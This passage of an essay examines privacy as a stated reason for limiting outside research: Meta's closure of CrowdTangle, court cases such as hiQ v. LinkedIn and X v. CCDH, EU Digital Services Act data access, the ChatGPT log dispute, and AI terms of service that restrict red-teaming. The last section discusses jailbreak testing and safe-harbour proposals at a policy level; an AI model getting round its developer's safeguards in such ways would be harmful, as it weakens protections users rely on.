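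Facebook began publishing such reports in 2021. They suggested that spam was often more common than political content, though researchers questioned how Facebook had reached its conclusions, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*.

Brian Boland, a vice-president who had overseen CrowdTangle, told Roose that the mood among executives changed once the tool "created press cycles Facebook didn't like". Boland knew the dispute first-hand, but he is not a neutral witness, because he left in 2020 partly in protest at the company's attitude to such research. He had also gone by the time of the break-up.

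Meta stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in 2022. Platformer suggests that the EU's Digital Services Act, which was about to require large platforms to share public data with researchers, may have kept the company from shutting the tool down that year. Meta released the Content Library more widely in November 2023, and on 14 March 2024 it gave CrowdTangle's users five months' notice that it would shut the tool down.

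### Why Meta said it was closing the tool

Meta gave its official explanation in a list of questions and answers on CrowdTangle's help site. It said that its data-sharing products were "evolving alongside technology and regulatory changes" and that closing CrowdTangle would let it "focus resources" on the Library, which would provide "useful, high-quality data". It added that it had designed the Library to satisfy new transparency rules "while meeting Meta's rigorous privacy and security standards". After the closure, Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) used almost the same words.

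*A window into Facebook closes* (2024) reports a further reason from a spokesperson, who told Nieman Lab that relying on CrowdTangle for misinformation research "may have caused confusion" because the tool did not measure reach.

The only mention of privacy in these statements describes the new tool. Meta did not accuse CrowdTangle or its users of exposing anyone's data, so outsiders have no accusation to test. In the NYU case, Facebook had listed the kinds of data that it said the researchers had wrongly taken. A critic who calls the CrowdTangle closure a privacy pretext attributes to Meta a reason that it did not give.

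The reasons Meta did give vary in quality. New regulation explains why the company built the Library, but not why it shut down CrowdTangle, which was open to more people. CrowdTangle lacked reach data, but Meta had that data and could have added it. The argument about resources is plausible, since one system is cheaper to run than two, but Meta published no costs to check it against.

People who knew CrowdTangle disagree about why Meta shut it down. Roose told Platformer that executives did so because it let journalists inform the public about what was happening on Meta's platforms. Silverman was less sure. *CrowdTangle co-founder Brandon Silverman says it's time to force companies to share* (Scire, 2024) relays his complaint that people made too much of Roose's tweets and his comment that the truth was "that Facebook is moving out of news entirely".

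Meta's other decisions fit Silverman's account. The company had been showing less news in its apps for years, and in February 2024 it announced that it would drop its news tab in the United States. The two explanations may apply to different periods. The evidence of embarrassment is strongest for 2020 and 2021, when executives were arguing about the lists. By 2024 Meta had little interest in news, and so little reason to maintain a product it had bought to serve publishers.

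### The two tools compared

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Platformer that the Library had "entirely outpaced" CrowdTangle. This was arguably true for the content it covers, because researchers could see for the first time how many people had viewed a post, and they could read the comments below it.

The Library consists of a website for searching and browsing and an API for larger queries. Researchers use the API inside a clean room, a controlled computing environment where they can analyse data but not export it. In a letter to US lawmakers, Meta said that the clean room protects against "unauthorized access and use of data". Clegg updated *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (2023) through 2024 as the Library gained features, and The Washington Times (2024) reported which Facebook profiles the Library covered when CrowdTangle closed. The table shows the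 tools at about that time.

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Public posts on Facebook and Instagram, without Reels (short videos) | Facebook pages, groups and events, plus profiles with a verified badge or at least 25,000 followers; Instagram business and creator accounts, plus some large personal accounts; Reels |
| Reach | View counts for videos only | View counts for posts |
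| Comments | Number of comments | Text of public comments |
| Speed | Almost real time, with engagement in 15-minute steps | "Near real-time" according to Meta, but without a record of how a post performed over time |
| Search | Keywords and phrases | Keywords, and exact phrases after an update in 2024 |
| Export | Downloads of public data, including automated ones | Spreadsheet files for posts by widely known people and organisations; clean room for the rest |
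| Who may apply | Newsrooms, researchers and others, until 2022 | Researchers at academic or non-profit institutions; fact-checkers who work with Meta |

Privacy probably shaped several entries in the right-hand column. A comment can come from a private person who did not expect anyone to study it, so keeping comments in a clean room makes sense. This reasoning is much weaker for a senator's public posts, and Meta seems to have accepted this. In February 2024 Clegg announced that researchers would be able to download posts by widely known figures without a clean room, because many researchers had asked for this. The original restriction on those posts had been tighter than Meta's own privacy standards required.

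### Newsrooms lose direct access

The last row of the table mattered most to journalists. Meta told commercial news organisations on its help page that they could keep using the statistics in Meta Business Suite, its toolkit for businesses, or find outside partners. Nieman Lab reported that the company also named paid monitoring services such as NewsWhip and Hootsuite. A reporter could apply for the Library only through a non-profit or academic institution, so most newsrooms lost direct access. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had used CrowdTangle to expose misinformation during the pandemic. Its *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) called the Library "virtually useless to journalists" under these rules.

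It is hard to see how privacy could justify barring a whole profession from searching posts that any user can read, and Meta didn't claim that it did. More likely, the company built the Library around the European rules, which cover researchers and non-profit groups, and left out everyone the rules did not mention.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who had helped Roose set up the Twitter account, told Columbia Journalism Review that those daily lists would have been impossible with the 2024 version of the Library. The ban on automated exports also affected his research. His project used CrowdTangle to detect groups of accounts that shared links in a coordinated way and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day.

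### What users and the founder made of the change

Clegg defended the closure by telling a conference that CrowdTangle measured only "a narrow cake slice of a cake slice". Engadget reported that he said on another occasion, "It was built for a wholly different purpose." It did begin as a product for publishers, but Facebook had spent years promoting it for other purposes, including to election officials, so its origins were a poor reason to take it away in an election year.

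Over 50,000 people signed letters and petitions asking Meta to keep CrowdTangle or at least postpone the closure, according to Kerr. Dozens of organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, made the same request in a May 2024 letter (CDT, 2024). They complained that the Library covered fewer accounts, restricted downloads and made researchers refresh every query after 30 days.

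In the same month, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed users. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that 32 of the 36 respondents expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied for the Library, and four had been given access. People who fear losing a tool are more likely to answer such a survey, and some of the other seven applicants may still have been waiting for a decision. The numbers therefore illustrate the complaint but don't measure how common it was.

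The application was one obstacle. Applicants for the API needed approval from an ethics board, signatures from their institution and proof of technical skills. The University of Michigan's Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), rather than Meta, decides who gets access. Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas at Austin said some applications had been pending for a month or longer.

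Other testers were more positive. Lena Frischlich of the University of Southern Denmark found the API hard to use for people who cannot program, but she credited Meta's developers with listening to researchers and then adding comments and some downloads. Naomi Shiffman, who used both tools at the Oversight Board, thought the Library could eventually become the better one, but in March 2024 she still preferred CrowdTangle for its coverage of Instagram and its record of how fast a post was spreading.

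Silverman thought that the Library held much better data than CrowdTangle, but that far fewer people could get access to it and they would take longer to learn anything from it. He argued that journalists and civil society groups need to know what is spreading today, whereas academics had published nothing from one large project on the 2020 election until July 2023. He signed an open letter asking Meta to delay closing CrowdTangle. But he also told Platformer that he was happy with the overall trade, because European law now gave researchers a right to data from companies that had never offered any, and he did not think anyone could rely on companies such as Meta to share data voluntarily.

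### What later studies found in the Library

Meta answered some of these complaints by expanding the Library after August 2024. Threads, Meta's text-based network, was available on the Library's website by late September. Meta lowered the follower threshold for accounts from 25,000 to 1,000 in November, and to 100 a year later.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared the Library with what a user sees. They ran an Instagram account that posed as an ordinary user interested in the US presidential election. From July to November 2024, they recorded every post that Instagram recommended to it in the Explore feed, which shows public posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. They then looked for the same posts in the Library. Because the Library replaces Instagram's post numbers with its own and can't be searched by web address, they had to match posts by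 automated searches and check doubtful cases by hand.

Under the threshold of 25,000 followers, researchers could reach 50.65% of the recommended posts. Bekavac and Mayer calculated that a threshold of 1,000 would have raised the share to 88.55%, and one of 100 to 97.53%. The last two figures are upper limits because they apply a new rule to old posts and ignore other reasons a post might be missing. The comparison also rests on one account with a strong interest in politics. Even so, a gap of nearly half is too large to be due to chance. Unfortunately, the lower threshold came on 11 November 2024, six days after the election.

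A follower threshold can protect privacy, because someone with 300 followers may not think of themselves as a public figure even if their account is public. But when Meta later lowered the threshold, it said the change would help researchers in smaller countries, where prominent accounts have fewer followers, and did not suggest that it had given up any protection. If a threshold of 100 meets Meta's privacy standards, the threshold in force when CrowdTangle closed excluded a great many posts that those standards would have allowed.

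The study also found gaps that don't depend on an account's follower count. For one Instagram post, the platform sent 236 data fields to the user's browser, while the API returned 100 and the Library's website 14. Bekavac and Mayer could only infer what the missing fields mean, but judging by their names, some record whether Instagram had flagged the post, limited its spread or refused to let its author pay to promote it. Researchers would need those fields to study Meta's own decisions. Because the fields seem to describe what the company did to a post, privacy is not an obvious reason to withhold them.

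Researchers may also make only 1,000 queries and collect 500,000 records a week, with a separate limit of 500,000 comments. In the posts that Bekavac and Mayer collected on Instagram and TikTok, the ten with the most comments had between 240,000 and 3.2 million each, so one popular post can use up a week's allowance. According to Bellingcat's guide for investigators, *Meta Content Library*, exports count towards the same weekly cap on records.

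The rule on deleted posts has the best privacy argument. Meta regularly sends researchers a list of content that is no longer available, and they must delete their copies and certify the deletion. This protects users who regret a post, but it also makes researchers delete posts that Meta took down for breaking its rules, which are often the ones misinformation researchers most want to keep. Bekavac and Mayer did not measure the effect on Instagram. On TikTok, which has a similar rule, they found that 54% of the political posts in their sample were still online at their last check, compared with 79% of the others.

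Some researchers could not use the Library at all. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that collected Facebook posts from early 2022 until CrowdTangle closed. The project then stopped covering Facebook because its software needed to combine data from several platforms, which the Library's clean room did not allow. For Instagram, it switched to scraping, which the researchers acknowledge is less reliable than an API. Restrictions meant to keep data under control thus pushed them towards the practice that Facebook had punished at NYU.

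### The missing half of Facebook's US users

Researchers who can only work with data that a company has prepared must trust the company to prepare it correctly, and Facebook had already failed to do so at least once.

In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, academics founded a consortium called Social Science One to give researchers privacy-protected Facebook data. More than a year and a half later, the consortium's leaders complained in a statement on the Social Science Research Council's website that Facebook had still supplied only a reduced dataset "extremely limited in scientific value". Facebook gave some researchers access to CrowdTangle while they waited.

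The full dataset came out in 2020. It summarised how people had interacted with 38 million web links, each shared publicly more than 100 times, and contained over 10 trillion numbers, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. Facebook used differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to hide what any particular person did.

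The noise in Facebook's dataset was meant to protect the people who had clicked on the links. Political Data Science (2020) missed this purpose when it argued that Facebook was using privacy to withhold data, on the grounds that the links were in the dataset in plain text and links have no privacy. The noise did make the data less accurate, but researchers knew this and could allow for it.

Facebook had accidentally omitted all US users with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its users in the country, from the data it gave researchers. Researchers had worked with the data for about two years before Giglietto noticed that it did not match Facebook's new report on widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). On 10 September 2021, Facebook admitted the mistake and apologised on a call with about three dozen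 researchers. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes the Washington Post as saying that the error affected an unknown number of academic papers but not the data on other countries.

The privacy protection did not cause the error, but it left researchers with only noisy totals and no list of users in which they might have noticed that half were missing. The gap became apparent only through a second publication from Facebook.

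In July 2021, Allen, Mobius and colleagues published *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, a study of how far the dataset exaggerated the share of clicks that went to fake news. They repeated the analysis with corrected data in an addendum (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022). Fake news made up 10% of clicks in the flawed data for December 2018 and 7% in the corrected data. The missing users had clicked on fake news less often than the others, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. This counts against any suspicion that the company left them out to make itself look better.

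The corrected figure was still too high for Facebook as a whole. In a representative sample from the measurement firm Nielsen, fake news accounted for only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. The main cause of the gap was Facebook's announced rule limiting its data to links with more than 100 public shares, which overrepresented fake news because people who see it are more likely to share it publicly. When Allen and colleagues used CrowdTangle's share counts to apply the same limit to the Nielsen sample, they also got 7%. The match gave them confidence that they had found the cause. They could make the comparison only because the Nielsen data did not come from Facebook and CrowdTangle let them count public shares themselves.

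## Courts and regulators examine the privacy reason, 2019 to 2026

Facebook judged for itself whether Ad Observer endangered its users' privacy, and Meta chose the privacy standards for its Content Library. A company that defends such a decision in court or before a regulator has to convince someone else, as LinkedIn and OpenAI had to in the United States. European law has taken part of the decision away from the largest platforms. Judges and officials mostly asked how strong the privacy interest was and whether safeguards could protect it, and they seldom needed to decide whether the company was sincere.

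### Van Loo's theory of privacy pretexts

Legal scholars had noticed the pattern outside research too. In *Privacy Pretexts*, Van Loo (2022) argues that institutions increasingly use privacy arguments against the individuals privacy is supposed to protect. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, cite privacy to keep information from competitors. Financial institutions under investigation withhold files from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, saying they must protect sensitive customer data.

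The banking example is closer to outside testing of a product, because the regulator wants the files so it can examine the institution that holds them. The investigation may also be meant to help the customers in those files.

Van Loo sees "an element of truth" in the privacy arguments, as in most pretexts, which makes them hard to dismiss. As a remedy, he proposes "allied access". Individuals have "data allies", such as digital helpers, competitors and regulators, who need personal data to advance those individuals' interests. He wants privacy law to promote access for these allies, and he thinks the field has become too suspicious of economics and of access by outsiders.

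It is hard to decide who counts as an ally. A regulator has a public duty, but a competitor wants the data for its own business and may sell what it learns to someone whose interests conflict with those of the people the data describes. The best-known American case on scraping involved such a competitor.

### LinkedIn's privacy argument against hiQ

hiQ Labs was a business, not a research group. It scraped names, job titles, work histories and skills from public LinkedIn profiles and sold its analyses to employers. One product, Keeper, tried to identify the employees whom other companies were most likely to recruit. Another, Skill Mapper, summarised the skills of a client's workforce.

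In May 2017 LinkedIn demanded that hiQ stop scraping its site, and warned that continuing would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. hiQ sued, and a district court ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking it while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld that order in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2019). The Supreme Court set the ruling aside in 2021 and asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it in light of a new decision on the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in April 2022.

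LinkedIn argued that making a profile public does not mean agreeing to every use of it. More than 50 million members had chosen "Do Not Broadcast", a setting that stops LinkedIn from telling their contacts about profile changes. LinkedIn said this showed that many members did not want their employers to learn that they might be looking for another job. An employer warned by Keeper might offer the employee a bonus, but it might also cut off the employee's access to sensitive information or fire them.

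In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, Berzon (2022) wrote for the court that this argument had some merit but gave reasons to discount it. LinkedIn's privacy policy told members that others might see whatever they posted. Nobody had shown why people chose "Do Not Broadcast", and many may just have wanted to spare their contacts annoying notifications. An employer could also look at a public profile directly. LinkedIn itself sold a product called Recruiter that let recruiters follow people without their knowledge and receive alerts when their profiles changed.

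The comparison with Recruiter is a good test of LinkedIn's stated reason because it shows how the company treats the same data when it makes money from them. But a footnote in the opinion weakens the comparison. Recruiter sent no alerts about changes by members who had chosen "Do Not Broadcast", the setting on which LinkedIn's argument relied. hiQ could presumably still have found those changes by comparing copies of a profile over time. The point about employers is also weaker than it looks, because a manager learns much less from checking one profile than from software that monitors the whole workforce.

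### What the court said about LinkedIn's motive

hiQ accused LinkedIn of interfering with its contracts with clients such as eBay, and LinkedIn answered that it had a legitimate business purpose. Under California law, LinkedIn had to prove that defence, and Judge Berzon cited an earlier ruling that the "determinative question" is whether a company asserts its interest in good faith or as a pretext.

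The timing of LinkedIn's letter to hiQ looked bad for LinkedIn. Its staff had attended hiQ's conferences since October 2015, and one of them had received an award there in 2016. In June 2017, a month after the letter, LinkedIn's chief executive said on television that the company hoped to use its data to tell employers which skills they would need. LinkedIn later launched Talent Insights, which did some of what hiQ's Skill Mapper did. Berzon wrote that LinkedIn's development of a similar tool undermined its claim to have its members' privacy in mind.

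Other evidence supported LinkedIn. The company blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day and had restricted more than 11 million accounts it suspected of breaking its rules. LinkedIn therefore did not invent its ban on scraping to stop hiQ, although it may have had a special reason to enforce the ban against hiQ when it did.

The court decided only whether the temporary order should stand, and did not find that LinkedIn's privacy reason was a pretext. Because hiQ would probably go out of business without the order, it needed only to raise "serious questions" about its legal claims. The appeals judges could overturn the district court's weighing of the harms only if it was unreasonable. Citing hiQ as proof that a platform lied about privacy therefore overstates the ruling.

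The members whose privacy was at issue also had no direct part in the case. The court weighed hiQ's survival against the risk that LinkedIn would lose its members' goodwill, so it treated their privacy largely as an asset of LinkedIn's. This fits the complaint in *Untangling Privacy and Competition* (Bamberger and Corren, 2026) that competition law systematically favours corporate interests over consumer protection and so works against privacy. hiQ's claim concerned contracts, not antitrust, but the judges treated a dispute about personal data mainly as one between two firms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group with no product to protect, had sided with LinkedIn.

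In weighing the public interest, the court worried that companies would create "information monopolies" if they could decide, on any basis, who may collect data that they do not own and already make public. hiQ had pointed out that academic researchers also scrape data. The order still let LinkedIn defend its servers against attacks, so the judges did not have to choose between public access to data and security.

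### How hiQ lost on its contract

The 2022 opinion helped scrapers mainly against claims under the CFAA. The court thought that collecting data that a website shows to anyone is probably not access "without authorization". It distinguished an earlier case in which the company Power Ventures kept accessing password-protected Facebook profiles after Facebook told it to stop. So hiQ's victory is much less helpful to a researcher who needs to log in to Facebook than to one who scrapes pages that anyone can open.

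The court also warned that a website might have other claims, including breach of contract. LinkedIn's User Agreement, which hiQ had accepted, prohibited scraping. Later in 2022 the district court ruled that hiQ had broken the agreement by scraping and by using contractors who used fake accounts. In December the companies agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its scraping of LinkedIn.

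LinkedIn won on the contract without having to show that hiQ had harmed anyone's privacy, so the years of argument about what members expected did not decide the outcome. This matters for researchers because Facebook also relied partly on its terms when it objected to Ad Observer, and a platform that can enforce its terms may never have to defend its publicly stated ethical reason.

The Ninth Circuit was more receptive to a privacy reason in 2023, when the games company Epic challenged Apple's refusal to allow other app stores on the iPhone. Apple said that its control protected users' privacy and security, and the court accepted this as a legitimate way to compete with Android phones. Epic then had to show that a less restrictive arrangement would work about as well, and it failed. The outcome differed from hiQ partly because Apple could point to a system for reviewing apps, and partly because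 the burden of proposing a workable alternative fell on Epic, whereas LinkedIn had to justify blocking hiQ.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

A judge had the chance to say much more about motive in X's 2023 lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had published reports accusing X, formerly Twitter, of letting hate speech and misinformation spread. X sued over how CCDH had obtained data for those reports. Its claims included breach of contract, because CCDH had scraped posts despite X's terms, and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). X complained more about unauthorised data collection than about its users' privacy, so the case tests a related reason rather than the privacy reason itself.

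Judge Charles Breyer of the federal district court in San Francisco dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2024, writing, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." The evidence was in X's own complaint, which asked for tens of millions of dollars to make up for advertising it had lost after CCDH published its reports. If X was right about why advertisers left, they did so because of what the reports said, not because CCDH had scraped data. Yet X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

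Breyer's method of comparing the harm a company complains of with the remedy it wants is useful in other disputes. If X had cared mainly about data collection, it could have sought the cost of the scraping or an order for CCDH to delete the data. The comparison also counts against Facebook's decision to disable the NYU researchers' accounts, because doing so left their browser extension running. It counts less against LinkedIn, which wanted hiQ to stop the scraping it objected to.

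The ruling does not give researchers a general right to scrape. Breyer applied a California law that lets defendants quickly end weak lawsuits aimed at their speech, and he judged the claims before the sides exchanged evidence. A platform that sought a modest remedy for a proven breach of its terms might do better. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, the Institute and several civil-liberties groups had argued to the court against using contract claims to punish criticism or to recover damages for harm to a company's reputation.

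X appealed. In a post that Nayar, a legal intern at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, helped write, the foundation repeated that X wanted to stifle criticism. The foundation is an advocate, but its view is close to what Breyer had concluded. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, reported that the appeals judges seemed sceptical of X at the hearing on 30 September 2026. One questioned its claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The judges did not decide the appeal at the hearing, and judges sometimes rule differently from what their questions suggest.

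### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

American researchers mostly reach a judge only after a platform has blocked or sued them, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a regulator decide earlier. Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It offers researchers one route to data that a platform keeps internally and another to data that it already displays.

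To get internal data, a person must become a "vetted researcher". Applicants have to:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, or the measures that platforms take against them
- show that they need the data and that their request is proportionate
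- show that they can keep the data secure and protect personal information
- commit to publishing their results free of charge

The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, decides whether to approve an application. For Meta, X and TikTok, that country is Ireland. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.

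The platform then has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend the request. It may do so only if it does not have access to the data, or if handing it over would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way of meeting the request. The coordinator decides whether to accept the change.

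Protecting user privacy is one of the conditions researchers must meet, rather than a separate ground on which a platform can object. Researchers have to describe the technical and organisational measures they will take to protect personal data, and EU data-protection law still applies. A platform that fears for its users can still say so, and it could try to present the danger as a security problem, but the regulator will already have examined the researchers' safeguards. This arrangement gives weight to users' privacy without letting the company under study use it to veto the research.

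Researchers could not properly use the route to internal data until the Commission adopted detailed rules. It did so in a delegated act in July 2025, and the rules took effect on 29 October that year. Platforms must publish an overview of the data researchers could request. The coordinator sets the conditions of access according to how sensitive the data are, and can require researchers to analyse them in a secure environment. Researchers may therefore have to work in a clean room much like the one around the Meta Content Library, but a regulator would decide whether the data are sensitive enough to require one.

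The other route gives researchers less protection against a reluctant company. Researchers, including those at non-profit groups outside universities, may ask for data that anyone can see on the platform. They must meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and proportionality, but no coordinator vets them first. In practice, the platform designs the application form and the tools and interprets the conditions. Regulators can correct it only later.

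### The Commission's cases against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission's main actions on researcher access have concerned this public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, partly over X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and its archive of advertisements. The Commission also objected that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data independently, for instance by scraping, and that its procedures put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X's ban on scraping therefore counted against it, at least where the ban kept out researchers whom the law protects, whereas a similar ban had ended hiQ's business with LinkedIn's data in California.

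The European Commission opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024, partly because Meta was withdrawing CrowdTangle shortly before elections to the European Parliament, without what the Commission considered an adequate replacement. In October 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that both Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data, and often left them with partial or unreliable data. The companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If it confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

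Meta denied that it had broken the law and pointed to improvements it had made to its tools. TikTok cited privacy, saying that a demand to relax its safeguards would put the DSA in direct tension with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It asked regulators to explain how companies should reconcile the two.

TikTok had grounds for caution, since Ireland's data-protection authority had fined it €530 million in May 2025 for unlawfully sending European users' data to China. Yet that case concerned TikTok's own handling of data, not the release of public posts to qualified researchers. TikTok's request for guidance was the stronger part of its reply, because a company truly caught between two laws has more reason to want a regulator to resolve the conflict than one using it as cover. But either company could easily make such a request in public, so it does not show whether TikTok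 was using the conflict as cover.

### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

Companies also cite privacy when they resist giving evidence to an opponent in a lawsuit. Richards (2022), in *The GDPR as Privacy Pretext and the Problem of Co-Opting Privacy*, studied cases in which European defendants told courts that the GDPR required them to black out every name in relevant documents, even where a protective order already restricted the use of those documents. Richards thinks this misreads the regulation and departs from its purpose, and expects such tactics to spread as privacy rules expand.

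OpenAI raised a privacy objection in a dispute of this kind, over data much more personal than names in business files. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted records of ChatGPT conversations to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their articles.

The two sides first disputed the deletion of conversation logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under it ended in September. This objection had substance, because people who delete a conversation reasonably expect it to disappear, and most of them had nothing to do with the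 lawsuit.

The second dispute was about handing over the logs. The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's proposal to provide a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that seemed to involve the plaintiffs' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant and that handing over all of them would needlessly expose its users' private conversations.

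Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that identified users. She declined to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Both judges accepted that users had a privacy interest but thought the safeguards protected it well enough, because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited who could see it and how they could use it.

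The judges also disagreed with OpenAI that conversations containing no copied articles were irrelevant. Such conversations can matter because OpenAI's "fair use" defence depends partly on what people do with the product and how it affects the market for the original articles. Stein added that the law did not require Wang to choose the least intrusive way of obtaining the evidence. OpenAI had compared the logs to the secretly recorded phone calls at issue in an earlier case, but Stein pointed out that ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily.

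That last argument is the least reassuring for users. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness has not chosen to tell a newspaper's lawyers, and removing names does not always hide who is speaking. The ruling is better justified by the safeguards and by a problem with OpenAI's alternative, which would have let the defendant decide which conversations counted as evidence against it. The NYU team faced a similar problem when Facebook offered it only advertisements Facebook had already classified as political.

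OpenAI could sincerely want to protect its users and also prefer not to give its opponents 20 million examples of what its product does. The court addressed the privacy concern by limiting how the plaintiffs could use the logs, so neither judge had to find that privacy was a pretext or assess how much the other motive mattered.

The news organisations could get the logs as evidence in their lawsuit because they had legal claims against OpenAI and a judge could compel it to produce them. The protective order barred their lawyers and experts from using the conversations for other purposes. An academic who wanted the same 20 million conversations to study how ChatGPT answers medical questions would have had no such claim, and OpenAI could have refused without having to justify the refusal to a judge.

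## Outside testing and welfare rules at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

AI developers decide who may open an account and what the holder may do with it, so someone who wants to test a model against its developer's wishes has no more leverage than an academic who wants OpenAI's chat logs. Developers were already using that power against researchers in early 2024, more than a year before Anthropic let some of its Claude models leave abusive conversations for the sake of the models' possible welfare. A welfare rule therefore adds to control that developers already have.

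### How terms of service limit testing

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Most of the group's 23 members worked at universities, and many had run into the obstacles they described.

The main obstacle is that a red-teamer has to behave like a malicious user. Usage policies typically forbid prompts that draw out harmful answers, such as hate speech or help with weapons, but a red-teamer has to type those prompts to find out whether a model gives such answers. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or sue. Much of the best-known research on model flaws, including work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), was therefore against the terms of the companies that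 made the models.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies had good grounds. They did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who had helped show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation and gave no refunds, which cost him hundreds of dollars. Its bans on credit cards and email addresses also made it hard for him to open new accounts.

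Some terms seemed designed to protect the company more than the public. Midjourney said in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost Midjourney money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's access if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the New York Times lawsuit, it alleged, in part, that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

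Researchers who lost an account often had no clear way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement.

The survey is better evidence that these barriers existed than of how much research they prevented. According to the same researchers, OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. They learned about the policy's effects from informal conversations with colleagues who had chosen to do safety research, so their account leaves out anyone the rules had deterred entirely. Those colleagues said they chose milder tests than they wanted and shared sensitive findings only with people they knew. Many worked on Llama models because they could download the weights and run tests without an account that a company could close.

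### What was different from social media

Longpre and colleagues wanted AI research to avoid what had happened on social media. They cited cases such as Facebook's suspension of the NYU team and warned that AI companies might restrict access for similar reasons, because this can help them avoid embarrassing headlines and lawsuits.

AI developers have more control over researchers' access than platforms do. A person usually needs an account to use a leading model, and the answers are private. hiQ could collect LinkedIn profiles that anyone could open, but nobody can scrape the answers ChatGPT gives to other people. Volunteers could donate their own conversations, as they donated ads to Ad Observer, but a tester who wants to try new prompts needs the developer to keep providing access.

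The group compared the overall effect to gatekeeping by platforms, "whether intentional or not". In 2024, the usual ethical reason for restricting testers was to prevent misuse, which is as real an interest as privacy, since criminals jailbreak models too. But companies applied the same rules to people who were looking for flaws in order to report them.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts.

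Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts breaking through technical protections on copyrighted works. It would also waive any of its own terms that forbade the research. In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company had declared open to testing
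- report flaws promptly
- keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days
- leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service

These conditions concern researchers' conduct rather than their identity. In a dispute, a court could review that conduct afterwards, and a criminal who merely claimed to be doing research would fail the test. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves in the narrower safe harbours they already offered to security researchers.

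A company can promise not to sue, but it cannot protect anyone from prosecution, and some kinds of images are illegal to produce whatever the purpose.

The technical safe harbour is harder to design because a company must distinguish researchers from abusers while both are using the service. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to do this. Universities, non-profits or a public body could vet researchers in advance and give them access keys traceable to the organisation, which would be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could review suspensions through an appeals process with published criteria, deadlines and reasons for each decision, and restore the accounts of genuine researchers.

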